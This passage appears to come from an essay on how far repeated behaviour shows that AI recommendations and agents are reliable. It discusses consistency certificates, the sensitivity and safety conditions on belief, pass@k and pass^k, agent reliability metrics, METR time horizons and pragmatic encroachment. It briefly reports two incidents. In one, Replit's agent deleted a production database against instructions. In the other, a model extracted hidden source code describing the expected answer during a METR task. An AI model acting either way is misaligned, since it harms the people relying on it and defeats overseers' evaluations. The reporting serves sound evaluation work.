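The consensus measure also ignores which option people chose. Suppose all 20 people prefer trains to motorcycles for safety, giving a consensus of 1. A model that firmly recommended motorcycles would still get Strong Warrant, and this would strengthen the correlation as much as a firm recommendation of trains.

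The expert-graded questions are a better check on this point. Experts named the preferred option in 30 of the 40 questions. Whenever a model's recommendation on one of these was rated above No Warrant, it matched the experts' choice. This is the best evidence that the certificate is related to the quality of the advice, but it comes from only 30 questions. The experts had also written or approved these questions as clear examples of their categories, so real recommendations may be less clear.

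### Whether a stable preference tracks the truth

Vardi and Sedoc draw on philosophers who assess a belief by considering what would happen in other circumstances. In 1981 Robert Nozick proposed a condition now called sensitivity, which requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. In 1999 Ernest Sosa instead defended safety, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. Keith DeRose had earlier treated a similar idea as a matter of degree. On his account, a person's position is stronger the further circumstances could change with her belief still matching the truth.

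Someone who reads "19 degrees" off a broken thermometer in a room that happens to be at 19 degrees has a belief that is neither sensitive nor safe. If the room had been warmer, as it easily could have been, the thermometer would have shown the same number. A belief can be safe without being sensitive. Suppose a shopkeeper gives a parcel to a courier who almost never loses one, and an hour later believes it is on its way. She would still believe this if the courier had lost it, so her belief is not sensitive. But it could not easily have been false, so it is safe.

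Both conditions compare a belief with the facts, whereas the certificate only compares a model's answer with its other answers. A model could therefore earn the certificate even if it would say the same thing whatever the facts were. For example, a "fixed" model might always prefer the device whose name comes first in the alphabet, and name the other device when asked which is worse. The table compares it with a "responsive" model that always recommends the better device. The second column stipulates which device is better.

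| Context | Better device | Fixed model | Responsive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| College students | Laptop | Laptop | Laptop |
| Engineering students | Laptop | Laptop | Laptop |
| Illustration students | Tablet | Laptop | Tablet |
| Primary-school children | Tablet | Laptop | Tablet |
| Resulting category | | Strong Warrant | Conditional Warrant |

The fixed model gets the highest category, above the responsive model, because its recommendation does not change with the facts. Vardi and Sedoc can reply that the certificate works as it should for the responsive model. The recommendation of laptops for college students has only Conditional Warrant, since it fails for illustrators, so the responsive model's certificate is correct and the fixed model's is mistaken.

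That reply is right, but it means the certificate shows a recommendation's warrant only if the model's preferences already follow the facts. A college that doubts the model's judgment can't settle the doubt by asking the same model for more judgments, much as Roxanne couldn't establish that her fuel gauge was reliable by reading it repeatedly.

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might assign Strong Warrant to everything, and that repeating the tests wouldn't reveal this. They advise organisations to try a model on many different recommendations before using it, and to look out for one that puts nearly all of them in the same category. This would expose the fixed model, which would get Strong Warrant on every question with a clear alphabetical order, but not a model that was stubborn about only one subject. For example, a model trained on a great deal of laptop advertising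 might respond to the facts about hotels and train journeys but prefer laptops whatever the facts, and its results over 100 varied questions could still look excellent.

Their other defence is that within each family of models, the more capable ones matched the expert grades better. If more capable models are less often stubborn or confused, their certificates deserve more trust. The trend supports this, but only for the kinds of questions the experts graded. Tan and colleagues also give a reason for caution, because the larger models in their tests made fewer errors overall but not fewer stable errors.

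A tester could look for sensitivity more directly by changing a relevant fact, such as by adding to the question that the college's main teaching software runs only on tablets. She can tell that this counts heavily in favour of tablets without knowing which device is better overall, so she doesn't need an answer key. A model that still recommends laptops has failed the test. One that switches to tablets has shown that it responds to a fact stated in the question, but not that it knows the relevant facts when they are left out.

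Under the certificate, the same switch would fail tier 2 because colleges with tablet-only software are a narrower context. A preference therefore gets a high category by staying the same, but it passes a sensitivity test by changing. Testing whether a model tracks the truth requires deciding beforehand which changes should affect its output.

Even a preference that passes both kinds of test may not be a belief. The models had to name one of the two options, so they could not suspend judgement, and a model might settle every close call by the same habit. Tier 1 tests part of what Herrmann and Levinstein call coherence, since a belief shouldn't change when someone rewords the question. But their standard of accuracy applies only where there is a fact to be accurate about, and there may be no fact about whether Spanish or Russian is more useful regardless of who is learning it. One may be more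 useful to a nurse in Texas and the other to a historian of the Soviet Union. If so, a stable preference for Spanish is neither accurate nor inaccurate, and the user needs a reason that suits her own purposes.

### What the college can do with a certificate

Vardi and Sedoc say that the certificate covers only a finite number of variations, and that leaving some out can make the category too high but never too low. They also say that the certificate alone should not be the basis for deciding whether to act. A category that is enough for a choice that is easy to reverse might not be enough for one that is hard to reverse.

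On a reliabilist view, the college would be justified in believing a Strong Warrant recommendation if such recommendations were mostly right. Nobody has a record that could show this for questions like the college's. Testers could build one for similar questions whose answers eventually become known, such as which of two suppliers will deliver on time, but they would have to assume that the results also applied to questions whose answers never do.

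The changes of preference may help the college more than the category does, because they give the purchasing officer something to investigate, which a recommendation that passes every test does not. If the model switches to tablets for illustration students, for example, she can ask the illustration department whether its students need to draw on a screen. If they do, she has a reason to buy them tablets that doesn't depend on how reliable the model is.

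## Agents that succeed on most attempts but not on every attempt

The purchasing officer can check a chatbot's recommendation with the illustration department before ordering, but an AI agent might place the order itself. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that researchers have no standard definition of an agent. They quote OpenAI, which defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic, whose definition requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A typical agent is a language model that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a booking system.

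Because agents act, their mistakes can do damage before anyone reads their output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent's usefulness here is the staff time it saves minus the time people spend checking its work and fixing its mistakes.

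Developers usually report an agent's average success rate, which leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Suppose an airline receives ten kinds of request in equal numbers and is choosing between two agents that each complete 90% of them. One always succeeds on nine kinds and always fails on group bookings, while the other fails on one run in ten of every kind. The airline could use the first agent safely by sending group bookings to a clerk, but it couldn't tell which requests to withhold from the second.

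### One success or eight in a row

Two measures bring out the difference. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has about a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs.

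| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

The right measure depends partly on whether someone can recognise a success. A mathematician with a proof checker needs only one correct proof out of eight attempts, so she should look at pass@k. Eight airline customers each need their own refund, and refunding one doesn't help the others, so the airline should look at pass^k.

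The formula for pass^k also assumes that runs fail independently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If an airline had a second copy of the erratic agent check the first, both could go wrong on much more than the 1% of requests (10% of 10%) expected if their failures were independent.

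### Measuring reliability in twelve ways

Rabanser and colleagues use "reliability" in the engineering sense. They derived four dimensions of reliability from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their systems, and they measure these dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail; whether they use the same kinds of action; whether they take them in the same order; how much their cost varies |
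| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats or tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, such as verifying a customer's identity; how much harm the violations do |

Their overall score is the average of the first three dimensions. They report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

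Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks, such as changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of it, injected faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data and tools. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

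Their metric for outcome consistency starts from the variance of a result that is either a success or a failure, p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 50%, where it is 0.25. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task scores 0.64 on outcome consistency, and one that succeeds on 50% scores 0. An agent that fails every time scores 1, so consistency alone doesn't show that an output is true, just as a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer can receive a certificate of Strong Warrant. Outcome consistency also doesn't require the agent to do the same thing each time, so an agent that booked five different wrong flights in five runs would still score 1.

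Five runs are also too few to measure this metric precisely. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the measured value is too high by 4p(1 − p)/5 on average, so an agent that succeeds half the time would get about 0.2 instead of 0. Four readers found a separate mistake in how an earlier version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper calculated the metric.

### What improved and what did not

Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

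Consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs, and even when they chose the same kinds of action, they often took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs vary more because these models have more ways of solving a problem.

Most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but some did worse when the researchers reworded a request. A customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" might therefore get a different result. The newest models generally handled rewording somewhat better.

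Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it became worse in some of the most recent models. An agent can be well calibrated, like the forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain, without helping the airline decide which bookings to check. Measured calibration also depends on the answer key. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, calibration improved for most agents, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

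Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and severe violations were rare.

The main finding depends partly on how the score works. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, which make up two ninths of the overall score, so that part of it had little room to rise. Outcome consistency also depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. If an agent's success rate on a hard task rises from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.64 to 0. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the score at first, and a small model may be consistent because it nearly always fails. The finding about discrimination on GAIA does not have this problem.

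The evidence is also narrow. The researchers used only two benchmarks, connected the models to tools in only one way on each, and relied on a language model to judge safety violations. Where they could, they set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in a model's output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest.

### Whether better agents will solve the problem

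One of the two objections Rabanser and colleagues answer is that a capable enough agent will also be reliable, so there is no need to measure reliability separately. They accept that an agent with perfect accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. As long as agents make mistakes, two with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, like the airline's steady and erratic agents.

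The arithmetic partly supports both sides. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can have an average outcome consistency anywhere from 0.64 to 1, but at 99% the range narrows to 0.96 to 1. Even at 99%, though, an erratic agent has only a 37% chance of handling 100 requests in a row without a mistake, while a steady one could do this every time if the airline sent the 1% of requests it can't handle elsewhere.

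The other objection is that people do not always want consistency. Someone who asks for party ideas would be disappointed to get the same five every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can weight the dimensions differently or leave some out. That is reasonable, but it means a buyer can't use a single overall score to judge which agent is more reliable for her purposes.

Reliability engineers ask for more than these metrics provide. Pan and colleagues, who cite the study by Rabanser and colleagues with approval, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which the system will operate, and evidence from those conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that researchers have not yet settled these requirements for agents. For example, an agent may encounter any web page or instruction, so nobody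 can list the conditions in advance. Rabanser and colleagues present their metrics as a way to start measuring reliability before the theory is ready.

Pan and colleagues also count a right answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning, and count it as a success when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the task to a person. The first judgement is close to Goldman's verdict on Nelson, who reached a mathematical truth by confused reasoning. It also means that the engineers are no longer judging the agent by its behaviour alone. Checking the agent's written reasoning may not be enough, since Pan and colleagues accept that it can be unfaithful to the process that produced the answer.

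### How long a task an agent can complete

Agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the evaluation organisation METR, proposed a measure of this called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes half the time. METR times experts on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the agent on each task six times, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

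P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes an expert, h is the 50% time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025), relayed METR's time horizons for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the curve held at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%.

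METR does not publish a 99% time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and faulty tasks would distort the result. Even in the simplest case, being 95% confident that a success rate is above 99% takes 299 successes with no failures.

In May 2026 METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The 16-hour figure therefore shows that the model reached the limit of the test, but not how far past that limit it could go. The 3-hour figure is below the limit, but it comes from the same curve, so it also depends on how well the curve fits.

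An agent's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% time horizon may be well above or below 50%. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance on each mixed task, pass^8 for the whole group would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if it had a 50% chance on every task. The agent was closer to the steady agent than the erratic one, but its user would still need to learn which tasks fell into each group.

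The measurements also depend on choices that readers of the chart don't see:

- In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. As models complete more of the tasks, such choices matter more.
- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. An 80% horizon in that range, such as GPT-5's, could therefore move a long way because of a small change in performance.
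- In June, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The last case, the extracted answer, matters most for whether behaviour is enough. It would appear as a success in a log that recorded only passes and failures, although it is no evidence that the agent could do the same work without an answer to extract. METR caught it by checking how the model had passed.

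METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, unlike much ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that 80% horizons on real research work are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. These are the companies' own data on their own work, so they may not represent other workplaces, but they are a reason not to assume that the 3-hour figure applies to ordinary jobs.

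METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the study of agent reliability, welcomed the broader tests and was not surprised by the result.

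### When 90% is good enough

Rabanser and colleagues remark that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The airline can see why by comparing the time each use takes. Suppose a clerk needs 10 minutes to handle a request by hand and 2 minutes to check the agent's work. When she checks, she catches every mistake before it takes effect and handles the affected request herself. A mistake that nobody catches takes 180 minutes to fix.

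| | Average staff time per request | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk alone | 10 minutes | – |
| Erratic agent, clerk checks everything | 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Erratic agent, nobody checks | 0.1 × 180 = 18 minutes | −8 minutes |
| Steady agent, clerk handles group bookings | 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute | 9 minutes |

The erratic agent is useful only when a clerk checks its work, and otherwise does more harm than good. The steady agent has the same success rate but can work unchecked, because the airline knows which requests not to give it.

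With the erratic agent, the airline should stop checking only if its success rate p satisfies

(1 − p) × 180 < 2 + (1 − p) × 10

which means that p must be above 98.8%. If an uncaught mistake took only 20 minutes to put right, the threshold would be 80%, and the airline could stop checking already. As with the treatment threshold on the hospital ward, the number depends on what mistakes cost.

### Whether stakes affect what a person knows

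The thresholds above concern what the airline should do. Some philosophers hold that the stakes also affect what people know, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended a version of it in 2002 with a pair of cases about a train. In one, a traveller on her way to see friends idly asks a stranger whether the train makes all the small stops, including Foxboro. He says it does and that the ticket seller told him so. In the other, a traveller hears the same thing from a similar stranger, but her career depends on reaching Foxboro in time. It seems that the first traveller knows the train stops there, while the second should ask someone else before boarding.

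Jason Stanley argued for a similar view of knowledge in 2005, using the example of a couple who wonder whether their bank will be open on Saturday. In one version nothing depends on it, and in the other they have an important bill to pay.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone knows something, she can rely on it when deciding what to do.
2. The second traveller can't rely on the train's stopping at Foxboro, because she ought to check.
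3. She therefore does not know that it stops there.
4. The first traveller does know, and has the same evidence.
5. What a person knows therefore depends partly on what is at stake for her.

Fantl and McGrath apply the same reasoning to justification. On their view, a belief can lose its justification when the stakes rise, even if the evidence stays the same.

Opponents, often called purists, hold that only factors connected with truth, such as evidence and reliability, can affect whether a person knows something. They usually reject the first step. Jessica Brown gave a counterexample to it in 2008. A surgeon who examined a patient in the morning knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, but she should still look at the notes before she operates. If this is right, a person can know something and still be obliged to check it.

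Defenders of encroachment can answer that the surgeon's hospital requires her to check whatever she knows, so her case doesn't show that knowledge is too weak to act on. Purists can also reply that the second traveller's anxiety may make her less confident, so she might not believe that the train stops at Foxboro. Surveys don't strongly favour either side. In a large 2019 study across many countries, David Rose and colleagues found little sign that stakes affect whether people say that someone knows something. That weakens the appeal to ordinary judgments about such cases, but it does not refute the first step, which is about what knowledge entitles a person to do.

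Suppose two airlines use the erratic agent. At each one, a manager who has seen the agent's 90% record believes that an unchecked booking is correct, and both bookings are. One airline loses 20 minutes to each mistake, and the other loses 180.

| | Mistake costs 20 minutes | Mistake costs 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate needed to skip the check | 80% | 98.8% |
| Pragmatic encroachment | The manager may know that the booking is correct | The manager does not know |
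| Purism | Both managers know, or neither does | Both managers know, or neither does |

If pragmatic encroachment is true, no single success rate is enough for knowledge in every use of an agent. At the second airline, the rate has to be at least 98.8%. At the first, 80% may not be enough, since knowledge may have a minimum standard that applies to everyone. A developer therefore can't certify once and for all that an agent is reliable enough for users to know its reports are true. Purists hold that the standard for knowledge or justified belief is the same at both airlines, and that only the standard for skipping the check varies.

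Pragmatic encroachment has odd consequences. If the second airline bought insurance that meant a mistake would waste only 20 minutes, its manager might come to know that the booking was correct without learning anything about the booking. An auditor with the same record and nothing to lose might also know that the booking was correct when the manager does not. A purist avoids both results, but has to explain why it sounds strange for the manager to say, "I know this booking is correct, but I had better check."

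A purist can also say that the two managers need different beliefs rather than different standards for the same belief. To let the agent work unchecked, the manager at the second airline needs good reason to believe that more than 98.8% of bookings will be correct. Her evidence does not support that belief, so she would lack justification for it even if mistakes cost nothing. Once the agent is working unchecked, she may believe nothing about any particular booking and have only accepted a policy of relying on them.

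Both sides can agree that an agent with more autonomy should meet stricter requirements. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that a bank claim only that an agent functions reliably at a stated level of autonomy, with the setting, kinds of action and controls also specified. At the third of the draft's five levels, a person approves every material action. At the highest, nobody approves actions as they happen, and software blocks any that fall outside set limits. An agent that fails a minimum safety requirement gets no profile, however good its average performance. This scheme resembles pragmatic encroachment, but a purist can accept all of it as advice about when to use an agent.

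The stricter a reliability requirement is, the less practical it becomes to show from a record of behaviour that a system meets it. To be 95% confident that the erratic agent's success rate had risen above 98.8%, the airline would need 254 successes in a row, which a large airline could collect in a day. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. Showing this from a record alone would take about three billion hours without such an error, or 34 years with 10,000 copies of a system running continuously. Pan and colleagues add that evidence may become invalid after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools, so the count might have to start again with every update. Aviation standards therefore also specify how developers must design and verify flight software.
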